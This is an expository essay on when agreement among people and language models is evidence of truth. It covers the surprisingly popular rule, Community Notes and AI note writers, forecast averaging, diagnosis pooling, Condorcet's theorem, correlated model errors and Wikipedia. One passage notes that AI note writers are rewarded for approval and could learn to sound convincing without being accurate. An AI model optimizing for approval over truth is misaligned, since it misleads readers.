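Both methods need answers to many questions from the same people. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that needs only one question. Each person answers it and predicts how everyone else will answer. We then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

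Most people who were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania said yes, probably because it is large and famous. The capital is Harrisburg. According to McCoy, quoted in RetailWire, only a third of a group of MIT students correctly answered "no", but the predicted share was only 23%. Because "no" was more common than predicted, it was the "surprisingly popular" answer.

The predictions work because the two groups know different things. People who answer "yes" have usually never heard that the capital is somewhere else, so they expect nearly everyone to agree with them. People who answer "no" know the capital is Harrisburg but realize that many others don't, so they expect to be outvoted. Both groups therefore predict many "yes" answers, and fewer people answer "yes" than predicted.

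Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help here, because the people who were wrong were about as confident as those who were right. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always work. They construct two questions with the same votes and confidence but opposite correct answers. The idealized respondents in this model know how the vote would split if the answer were "yes" and how it would split if it were "no", but not which answer is correct.

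| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions differ, and they lead to the correct answer both times.

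The rule also beat majority vote in the researchers' own tests with real people, making 21.3% fewer errors on 490 questions. It made 48% fewer errors on questions about state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. The tests also covered skin lesions, which dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. Art professionals know that most works are cheap, so they hesitate to call any one work expensive. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule corrects for this by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

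The rule fails when the respondents' evidence is misleading, because it can only select the answer that their evidence best supports. It also adds little when people can't predict each other's answers and so guess an even split. This may explain the weak result on general knowledge, where the average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions. Someone who wants a particular answer to win can also dishonestly predict that few people will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for accurate predictions to discourage this.

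A more worrying failure occurs when people underestimate how common a mistake is. Suppose 10% of the public believe that NASA faked the Moon landings, but on average people predict 6%. "Faked" is then the surprisingly popular answer. The rule is meant to pick out a minority with special knowledge, but it can also pick out a minority with a strange belief. The rule would also be of little use in the Haymarket dispute, where Messer-Kruse was almost alone. The actual and predicted votes for his view would both be close to zero, so chance would determine which was higher.

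### When opposing camps agree

In Community Notes, a program on the social network X, volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The program began as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar ones.

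The scoring algorithm converts the three ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0 and fits a model to them:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average of all ratings, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater usually is. X infers the rater's leaning, *f*ᵤ, from past ratings and doesn't ask about politics. In practice, negative values correspond to the left and positive values to the right. The note also has a leaning, *f*ₙ. If the rater and the note lean the same way, the product of their leanings is positive and raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for everyone's leanings, and X shows the note if *i*ₙ exceeds a threshold.

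Suppose the threshold is 0.40, the first two terms add up to 0.40 for every rater, and the raters have leanings of −1 or +1. Compare two invented notes:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, *i*ₙ | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Leaning, *f*ₙ | 0 | 0.50 |
| Predicted rating from the left | 0.85 | 0 |
| Predicted rating from the right | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Average if nine of ten raters are on the right | 0.85 | 0.90 |
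| Does X show it? | Yes | No |

Note B has the higher average because most of the raters share its leaning. The model discounts this and ranks Note A first.

The algorithm chooses the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the penalty pulls a note's score towards zero until the note has enough ratings to outweigh it. A good note with few ratings therefore scores poorly.

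Agreement between the camps is good evidence that a note isn't merely partisan, but weaker evidence that it is true. Both camps may share a misconception, as in the Philadelphia example. An accurate note may also fail to win agreement because one camp dislikes what it implies. The algorithm measures whether people found a note helpful, and raters who don't open the cited source can only judge whether the note sounds right.

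The best evidence on accuracy is a 2024 study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports this result, and Miller and colleagues work on the program. The study covers one medical topic, from before AI systems could submit notes. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how accurate notes on politics are, where evidence is often harder to interpret.

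A checker also should not treat a missing note as approval of the post. Among human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a final verdict, raters found 10.4% helpful and 9.0% unhelpful. The remaining notes, about 80%, got no verdict.

### Models as note writers

In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed that both people and language models write notes, but that only people rate them. X accepted the first AI writer on 2 September. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that a single bot, assigned the name Zesty Walnut Grackle, had published 1,143 notes by mid-November. A Tow Center analysis in Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes that the public saw each day.

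Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether it had found enough to justify a note, and published 1,614 notes. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

The human notes did better by the program's own standard, since X showed 18.0% of them and 13.1% of the AI notes. But raters marked 4.1% of the human notes as unhelpful, compared with 1.1% of the AI notes. The AI writer had a disadvantage, because X gave it access to a post only after enough users had flagged the post. On posts with both kinds of note, about two-thirds of the human notes came first. The AI notes also received fewer ratings, typically 22 compared with 51 for the human notes, and the algorithm penalizes notes with few ratings.

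Li and Bakker therefore also compared individual ratings. They emphasize that people across the political spectrum rated AI notes higher, but their figures imply an advantage of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The smallest advantage matters most in a system that requires agreement between camps. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The difference between the shares of AI and human notes that X would have shown was too small to rule out chance.

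The AI notes did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Raters also described them as less biased and better sourced. But Li and Bakker measured people's opinions of the notes and did not check whether the notes were accurate.

The use of AI to write Community Notes on X grew quickly in 2026. In February, X began testing notes that an AI system drafts and contributors then improve (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026). R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of data up to March, counted 27 enrolled AI accounts. Later in the year, bots were writing about half of the notes, by the news site Indicator's count.

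Most of that output comes from the Community Writer, which X's own team built on Grok models. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. When the Community Writer and somebody else both proposed notes that stayed up on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

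Part of this success comes from selection. One program predicts which posts will end up with a helpful note, and the writer skips most of the rest. Other programs reject weak drafts. Another deletes notes that seem likely to fail based on their ratings, sometimes after only three. Human writers could presumably raise their success rate too by choosing posts this way.

The AI notes seem mostly to have added to the human ones. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If AI wrote at least 52% of them at the end of that period, as it did in June, then people wrote at most 0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89 helpful notes for each one they wrote before. Human output may therefore have fallen by a tenth or more, but the AI notes more than made up for the loss. People also still cover posts that the bots miss. In June, 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no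 AI proposal. Indicator objects that the bots' languages and topics reflect how their operators set them up, and a higher total does not remove that bias.

The bigger concern is that the AI writers are rewarded for approval, which is related to accuracy but not the same thing. X lets an AI account submit more notes if raters liked its earlier ones. An account's score is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by all its recent notes. An account may submit 50 notes a day at 10% and 500 at 20%. The developers also trained one of the Community Writer's models on what people had found helpful before. A model could improve its score by learning what makes a note convincing, and raters who don't check the sources would not notice. Miller and colleagues report no test of whether the AI notes are true.

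This also affects anyone who uses Community Notes to check a language model. People still decide which notes the public sees, but a Grok model now writes many of them. Someone who tests Grok against these notes may be comparing its answers with its own earlier writing.

### Averaging forecasts

On X, people judge what a model writes. Another approach is to have both answer the same question and combine their answers. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* with forecasts, which have the advantage that the answer is not yet available to either people or the model.

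They used 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and attracted 925 forecasters. One question was whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before the new year. For each question, they asked twelve models for a probability three times each and took the median of all the answers.

The forecasts were scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

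The models' median scored 0.20 on average and the human median 0.19. This difference could easily be due to chance, but 31 questions are too few to reliably detect a moderate difference in either direction. The models tended to say yes. Their average forecast was 57%, although only 45% of the events happened. Taking the median helped, since only three of the twelve models did better alone. But one of those was GPT-4, which scored 0.15, so combining the best model with eleven mostly weaker ones apparently made the forecasts worse.

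In a second study, GPT-4 and Claude 2 each made a forecast, saw the human median and could then revise. Schoenegger and colleagues compared the revised forecasts with a simple average of the model's first forecast and the human median:

| | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Simple average with the human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

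Both models became more accurate after receiving the human forecast, but a simple average of the model and human forecasts was more accurate still in both cases. The differences were statistically significant.

Averaging has a built-in advantage under this score. If two forecasts differ by *d*, then

score of the average = average of the two scores − *d*²/4.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average of their forecasts, 70%, has a squared error of only 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the gap between the forecasts divided by four (0.4²/4), so averaging helps more when the forecasts are further apart.

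The average doesn't always beat the better forecaster, and in this example the first forecaster did better alone. Over many questions, averaging beats the better of two forecasters only if the mean of *d*²/4 is more than half the gap between their scores. Adding a poor model to a good crowd can therefore make the forecast worse. Schoenegger and colleagues compared the simple average with the models' revised forecasts, not with the human median alone, so their test doesn't show that the crowd gained anything from the models. GPT-4 and Claude 2 are also long outdated, and newer models might make better use of a human forecast.

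### Adding models to a group of doctors

Diagnoses are harder to average than probabilities, because doctors write them in their own words. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians on an online platform. They gave the same cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

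Software first matched every diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that two names for one disease counted as the same answer. Each diagnosis then scored 1 if it was first on a list, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if it was third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these scores by a weight for whoever wrote the list and added them up.

Suppose two physicians have a weight of 1 and a model has a weight of 1.5. One physician lists pneumonia, then a blood clot in the lung. The other lists heart failure, then a blood clot. The model lists a blood clot, then pneumonia. The totals are

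blood clot: 1/2 + 1/2 + 1.5 = 2.5

pneumonia: 1 + 1.5/2 = 1.75

heart failure: 1.

The clot comes first, although neither physician thought it the most likely diagnosis.

Unlike Dawid and Skene, Zöller and colleagues could calculate the weights from cases with known answers. They used a fifth of the cases for this and tested the method on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but all the physicians shared one, because many had diagnosed too few cases for anyone to estimate their individual accuracy.

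Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and all five combined did better than 85% of the physicians. But groups that included both physicians and models did better than groups of either alone. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the one model that was less accurate than the average physician usually helped a little.

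The mixed groups did better because physicians and models tended to miss different cases. The models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. If we pair one physician with the model that missed 34%, at least one of them lists the correct diagnosis in at least 76% of cases, compared with 66% for the model alone. The combined list may not capture all of this gain, because a correct diagnosis that only one of them suggested can still rank too low.

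These were written summaries with the relevant facts already collected, so the results may not carry over to a clinic, where a doctor first has to work out what to ask. The models are also old. As models improve, physicians will probably correct fewer of their mistakes, and the gain from combining physicians with models could shrink.

In ordinary practice, a physician sees the model's suggestion and decides how to use it, which may work less well than combining separate lists. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomized trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who used it as an aid evidently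 missed most of what it could have contributed.

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual physicians who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it in 35% to 47% of cases after seeing a model's advice. But some also gave up a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one. If physicians write down their own diagnosis first, as those on Zöller and colleagues' platform did, it is kept even if the model misleads them, and can still be combined with the model's answer.

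## When is agreement evidence that a claim is true?

Zöller and colleagues' mixed groups of physicians and models did well because the two tended to miss different cases. When judges make the same mistakes, a larger group may agree more strongly without being right more often.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. Suppose some judges vote on a yes-or-no question. Each has the same chance of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100%, just as a coin weighted towards heads is more likely to land mostly heads the more times it is tossed.

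If 11 judges answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Most people are wrong about whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, so asking more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

For judges like these, the strength of the evidence from a vote depends on the margin, not the size of the group. Each "yes" from a judge who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each "no" divides them by 1.5. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, a vote of 6 to 5 or 506 to 505 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, the same 60% probability as a single "yes" vote. A vote of 11 to 0 gives odds of 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1.

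### When judges share their evidence

A secret ballot prevents judges from copying each other, but it doesn't make their votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes also have common causes, such as the same witness reports, the same concepts and methods, or a noisy courtroom. If one judge is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the other judges are more likely to be wrong too.

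Suppose all the judges read the same case file. In three-quarters of cases the file is sound, and each judge has a 70% chance of being right. In the other quarter it is misleading, and the chance is 30%. Each judge is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority now does worse:

| Number of judges | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Same file, each right 60% of the time |
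|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

The shared file has little effect on the accuracy of a group of three judges but a large effect on a group of 101. When the file is misleading, a big group is almost sure to be wrong, so even a million judges would be right only 75% of the time.

This example illustrates what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a fundamental tension between Condorcet's two assumptions. Across all cases, the judges are usually right, but their votes are not independent. The votes become independent if we consider only the cases with a misleading file, but in those cases the judges are usually wrong. The entry therefore rejects the claim that a huge group is infallible and defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better than smaller ones, which is also true of the judges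 with the shared file.

For averages, such as crowd forecasts, a simple formula gives the number of independent judges that a group is worth. Suppose *n* judges each give an estimate, their errors have the same variance *v*, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. The error of the average then has a variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With *m* independent judges it would be *v*/*m*. If we set these equal, we get

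*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Correlation of errors, *r* | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A crowd whose errors correlate at *r* can never provide more evidence than 1/*r* independent judges, so at a correlation of 0.5 the limit is two. Someone with a hundred such judges gains more from adding one person with a different source of information than from adding another hundred like them.

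The formula is only a rough guide for votes, but small correlations matter for them too. In the case file example, the correlation between one judge being right and another being right is only 0.125.

### Could agreement make a claim true?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that the correct answer does not depend on what the judges decide. This assumption is false under the consensus theory of truth, which Dacko connects to his knowledge base. In the theory's simplest form, whatever a specified group agrees on is true, so agreement guarantees truth rather than just being evidence of it.

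Agreement doesn't make a claim true. If it did, the truth about the past would change whenever people changed their minds. If historians once agreed that the prosecution at the Haymarket trial had no evidence, that would have been true for as long as they agreed, whatever the chemists testified in 1886. It would also be hard to explain why Messer-Kruse read the testimony, since he could have settled the question by polling his colleagues.

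A more careful version defines truth as what people *would* agree on in an ideal discussion, where nobody pressures anyone else, and everyone judges claims only by reasons and evidence and wants to reach a rational agreement. This version allows an actual majority to be wrong. However, nobody can observe an ideal discussion. A vote on a website is at best evidence of how one would end, so a defender of this theory still has to ask when actual agreement is good evidence that a claim is true. The theory also has trouble with facts that left no evidence. An exact number of people were at the Haymarket rally when the bomb exploded, but if nobody counted them, no discussion could recover that number.

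When checking claims, it is safer to treat agreement as fallible evidence. Philosophers disagree about how good this evidence is. Kant thought metaphysics was not yet a proper science because metaphysicians could not agree, while John Stuart Mill argued that we need dissenters to correct us when we are wrong.

### What best explains the agreement?

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that when we have no other way to check a claim, we may believe it because a group of researchers agrees on it, provided that shared knowledge is the best explanation for their agreement. We reason the same way when we hear squeaking in the kitchen, find chewed cheese and a small hole, and conclude that there is a mouse.

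A group can agree on a claim without knowing that it is true. The group may be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped watch. Misleading evidence or a shared prejudice may also lead everyone to the same error and leave them little chance of noticing it, which Miller calls epistemic misfortune.

Experts may also publicly overstate how much they agree. In 1956, leading geneticists wrote a joint report for the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation and hid their major disagreements about safe levels. Miller takes this case from the historian John Beatty, who found that the geneticists feared physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves, and thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. A survey of published statements would have counted these geneticists as agreeing.

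According to Miller, knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together:

- The people share standards of evidence and basic concepts. Otherwise they may accept the same sentence but mean different things by it.
- The consensus rests on varied lines of evidence that seem to agree with each other, so that one bad instrument or archive could not have misled everyone.
- The people are socially diverse, which makes a shared bias or interest a less likely explanation.

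The conditions can be met to different degrees, and a consensus can exist despite some dissent. Miller's example is the consensus that HIV causes AIDS, which a few scientists still deny. He returned to the question in a short book, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (Miller 2024).

The condition about shared standards is in some tension with Condorcet's requirement of independence. People with the same standards are at least answering the same question, but a flaw in those standards may lead them all to the same mistake. Varied evidence is therefore important even when everyone judges it by the same methods.

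The Haymarket consensus seems weak on the second condition. If Messer-Kruse is right that scholars mostly repeated each other, their many books contain few separate examinations of the evidence. A group of chatbots would probably fail the second and third conditions, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

### 125 votes from five models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether voting makes models more truthful when nothing outside the models can confirm an answer. They used five open models, one from Google, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family. Each model answered 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and 100 each on general facts, common sense and future events. The researchers collected 25 answers per model to each question and also pooled all 125 votes.

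None of the five tested ways of choosing an answer was consistently better than asking a model once. The methods were a majority vote, the most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by the model's prediction of how popular its answer would be, and Prelec and colleagues' surprisingly popular rule. In predicting future events, every method did about as well as random guessing.

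On general facts, asking one model 25 times and taking the majority answer added little accuracy. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, was right 69.9% of the time when asked once, and its majority answer was right equally often. If its 25 answers to each question had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Instead, the model mostly gave the same answer again, so it repeated its errors. One of the OpenAI models improved from 74.0% to 79.9%, but with only 100 questions this could easily be chance.

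On the exam, the pooled answer was right on only 2 of 35 questions (5.7%). The surprisingly popular rule did so badly that always choosing the opposite answer would have been right 80% of the time. The models apparently lacked the informed minority that the rule depends on. But the exam's creators screened out questions that leading models could already answer, so the results exaggerate how often models are wrong together.

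Two accuracy figures for OpenAI's larger model on common sense probably come from different sets of answers. The model was right 65.0% of the time when asked once, but its majority answer was right only 41.2% of the time. Both figures can describe the same answers only if, on the questions the majority got wrong, at least 40% of the individual answers were right on average. Most of those votes would have been close, and close votes often change when repeated. Yet when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues changed the setting that controls how random the answers are, only 1.5% of the majority answers on common sense changed.

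Mathematics problems give better evidence of shared errors than yes-or-no questions, on which two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. A mathematics problem has endless wrong answers. Even so, in one set of problems, when more than one model was wrong, they reached the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Some of these shared errors may be natural slips that people make too.

The models also gave similar answers when there was no correct answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave them 10,000 strings of random characters, each followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. The kappa between some pairs of models was as high as 0.35. Kappa allows for a shared preference for one letter, so these models must have responded similarly to the strings themselves. Shared knowledge can't explain this, but the test didn't measure how much such habits contribute to errors on real questions.

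### Seven models with the articles in front of them

Voting worked better in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, a study published in August 2026. Romanov, Bax and Niederer had seven models, each from a different developer, collect information from research articles. They gave the models the articles, so the models did not have to rely on memory.

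In one part of the study, each model read ten papers on brain organoids, which are small, lab-grown pieces of brain-like tissue. For each paper, the models decided which of 23 reporting recommendations it met, such as stating how many organoids the researchers had sampled. Two scientists also made these 230 decisions and agreed with each other on 79.1% of them.

On the decisions where the scientists agreed, the majority vote of five runs of one model matched them 89.2% of the time, hardly more often than a single run did. The majority vote of five different models matched them 93.3% of the time. That 4.1-point difference is only seven or eight of about 182 decisions. The scientists could also have agreed on a wrong answer, and the researchers excluded the hardest cases, those on which the scientists disagreed.

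Repeating a question still helped identify doubtful answers. When a model gave the same answer in all five runs, it matched the scientists 93.2% of the time. This rate fell to 65.0% when one run differed from the other four and to 55.2% when the runs split three to two. A person with limited time could check the split answers first.

Another part of the study found errors in a table that Niederer and colleagues published in 2006. The table lists measurements of how strongly calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle, taken from 19 articles. The seven models extracted the same data from the 18 articles the researchers could obtain. At several points nearly all of the models disagreed with the table, and the researchers found that the table was wrong. It used an incorrect factor to convert one measurement into another, linked some results to the wrong magnesium level, and gave a temperature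 as 25°C instead of "room temperature".

Agreement between the models was good evidence here because the mistakes were in the table and not in the articles. If the models had recalled the published table from training, they would have repeated its mistakes.

### Why voting helped in one study and not the other

In both studies, repeated runs of one model added almost nothing. The studies differ on whether pooling different models helps, probably mainly because Romanov and colleagues gave their models the source articles. Models can still misread an article, but different models often make different mistakes. Opus 4.7 got none of the expected values from one difficult article, while Kimi K2.6 got 94.3% of them. On another, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 17.1% and GPT-5.5 got 100%. Other models can outvote mistakes like these. Without a source, pooling can only combine what the models learned in training,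 which tends to include the same errors.

The models did much worse when they had to find the articles themselves. GPT-5.5 reported 95.7% of the expected details correctly when it had the articles and an expert's instructions, but recovered 37.1% when it had a research tool and no articles. The best system found only about half of the articles behind the 2006 table.

Condorcet's condition that each judge be right more than half the time also explains part of the difference. On the organoid papers, single answers matched the scientists about 89% of the time, which is high enough to meet that condition. On the exam questions, no model was right more than 29% of the time, and on future events the models were right about half the time. Voting could not have helped in either of those cases, even if the errors had been independent.

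The tests also differ in precision. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used 100 questions per set, which left their scores uncertain by about eight to ten points in each direction. They could therefore have missed a gain of four points, but not the jump from 70% to 98% that independent answers would have produced.

Even the organoid result is well below what models with independent errors would achieve. If five models are each right 89% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority should be right about 99% of the time. Three such models would reach 97%. The five actual models reached 93.3%, so they must have shared many of their errors, unless the two scientists were wrong.

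Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say they would expect a different result if, for example, the models had access to sources or had been trained on separate data. Their title is therefore consistent with Romanov and colleagues' findings. A vote among models can help correct misreadings of a source, but it can't replace the source.

### When a model agrees with Wikipedia

Agreement is evidence for a claim only if the two sources would probably have disagreed had the claim been false. A model that learned from Wikipedia will often repeat Wikipedia's mistakes. In IBM's *Can humans and bots share the Internet?*, Lane Becker, who heads the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial subsidiary, says of Wikipedia's content that "it's used in every LLM." He sells access to that content, and few people outside the laboratories know exactly what each model is trained on, but hardly anyone doubts that the overlap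 with Wikipedia is large.

The earlier example of 10,000 claims shows what the overlap does to agreement. Suppose Wikipedia is wrong about 300 of them, and the model is wrong about 5% of the claims that Wikipedia gets right. The two then agree on 9,215 true claims, plus however many of Wikipedia's errors the model repeats:

| Share of Wikipedia's errors that the model repeats | False claims on which both agree | Chance that an agreed claim is false |
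|---|---|---|
| 5%, as with independent errors | 15 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 150 | 1.6% |
| 90% | 270 | 2.8% |

A claim in Wikipedia had a 3% chance of being false before anyone consulted the model. Agreement from an independent model would reduce that chance to 0.2%, but agreement from a model that repeats 90% of Wikipedia's errors would leave it almost unchanged.

Checking a model's answer against Wikipedia is still worthwhile. If Wikipedia supports the claim, we know that the claim is about as reliable as Wikipedia, which is much better than knowing only that a chatbot made it. But it is a mistake to count the model's answer as independent evidence. If five chatbots all learned a claim from the same article, their agreement doesn't make it more reliable.

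A better check is a source with independent access to the facts, such as the court record for the number of witnesses at the Haymarket trial. A model can help if it reads that record itself, as Romanov and colleagues' models read the articles.

### Model-written text in Wikipedia

Information also moves from models into Wikipedia. Ellia Lebleu is a founding member of WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers have searched for AI-generated text since 2023. According to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, she told IEEE Spectrum that software from the company Pangram flagged about 20% of new English Wikipedia articles and drafts as AI-generated in late 2025, and about 15% or 16% in early 2026.

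Lebleu calls these figures a "very conservative lower bound", because the software produced no false positives when she and Pangram tested it on text from before ChatGPT. That is a good test, though it can't rule out errors on recent text by people who have picked up a chatbot's style. The figures cover only new pages, including some drafts that never become articles, so readers probably see a smaller share. Lebleu says the fall may mean that English Wikipedia's stricter rules are working, or that the models are improving faster than the software that detects them.

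AI-generated text isn't necessarily wrong. Wiki Education, which helps students and academics edit Wikipedia, used the AI detector Pangram to check the articles its participants had created since 2022. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 articles, or about 6%, for AI-generated text. Wiki Education cares less about who wrote the text than about whether the sources support it, but its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* explains that flagged text is very likely to fail that check.

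Citation errors have become harder to spot. Editors could find invented references with a quick search, but newer models rarely produce them. Lebleu says real citations that don't support the text are "extremely commonplace". *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an AI-written passage in the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage cited German and French works that exist but were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. Software that only checks whether a reference exists would have passed both.

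Volunteers therefore have to open the sources. They look for suspicious passages, compare each with the work it cites, and check the page's history to see who added it. 林 notes that a high score from detection software is not enough to justify deleting an article quickly.

All this takes far longer than generating the text did. Lebleu is suspicious, for example, when an editor creates five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes. Another volunteer has built a program that uses a model to check whether sources support an article's claims. Lebleu warns that the program will sometimes be wrong and thinks it is most useful for filtering out clear cases. If the program's model has some of the same tendencies as the model that wrote the article, it may miss some of the article's errors.

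### One mistake, several sources

A model's false statement can gain support that looks independent. Suppose a chatbot writes that the court in the Haymarket trial heard from about fifty witnesses, and somebody pastes this into Wikipedia. A journalist takes the number from Wikipedia, and a careful editor sees that the Wikipedia sentence lacks a source and adds a link to the journalist's article. Later, developers train a new model on both pages. A checker who asks the new model about the witnesses will find that its answer matches Wikipedia and the article. All three count as one source, because the number in each came from the first chatbot.

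People caused such circular citations before language models, by copying each other. Models make them more common because they produce plausible statements quickly, and because systems such as Grokipedia republish Wikipedia's content in another form. Comparing the sources' dates helps to detect the circle, but counting the sources doesn't. If no source gives the number before it appeared in Wikipedia, all later sources may have taken it from that edit. Forethought's proposed tool for tracing claims would search for such circles automatically.

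Training on model output can also make knowledge disappear, which researchers call model collapse. In a simple example, a model starts with a million statements, some of them duplicates, and writes a new collection of a million by picking from the old one at random, with repeats allowed. The next model learns only from the new collection. A statement that occurs once has a 37% chance of not being picked. After ten rounds, about 84% of the statements that began with one copy have vanished, compared with about 3% of those that began with 20 copies.

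Real models don't copy at random, so these percentages are not forecasts. But models already get rare facts wrong most often, as Kalai and colleagues' result predicts, and a checker has the fewest other sources for those facts. In this calculation, the loss stops if every new model also learns from the original collection, which gives developers a reason to preserve human-written text. According to Lebleu, some AI companies regard a purely human-written Wikipedia as valuable for training.

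A checker can use old text in the same way. A copy of Wikipedia saved in mid-November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release, contains almost no chatbot text, so a claim in it can't have come from one of today's models. It would be a good source for the number of witnesses at an 1886 trial, but not for the name of Britain's current prime minister, because it would still list Rishi Sunak.

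## What can check a claim that no human source contains?

A checker that uses a saved copy of Wikipedia may find how many witnesses testified in 1886, but it won't find a theorem that somebody proved last week. The best verdict it can give a new claim from existing sources is "not covered". If the claim also overturns accepted opinion, the checker will mark it "contradicted", as it would an ordinary mistake.

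### When the astronomy books were wrong

In 1600 nearly all astronomers believed that planets move in circles or combinations of circles. The idea came from ancient Greece, and Copernicus kept it in 1543 when he put the Sun at the centre. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had spent decades recording the planets' positions with very large instruments. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) recounts that he could not find a simple path for Mars that fitted his records. After Brahe died in 1601, Johannes Kepler inherited the data. Kepler's best model built from circles was wrong by up to eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Observations older than Brahe's were too rough to expose an error that small. In 1609 Kepler published his conclusion that Mars moves in an ellipse.

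A checker with every astronomy book of the time would have marked Kepler's claim as contradicted. Most claims that conflict with textbooks are wrong, but such a checker can't distinguish the rare discovery from the errors.

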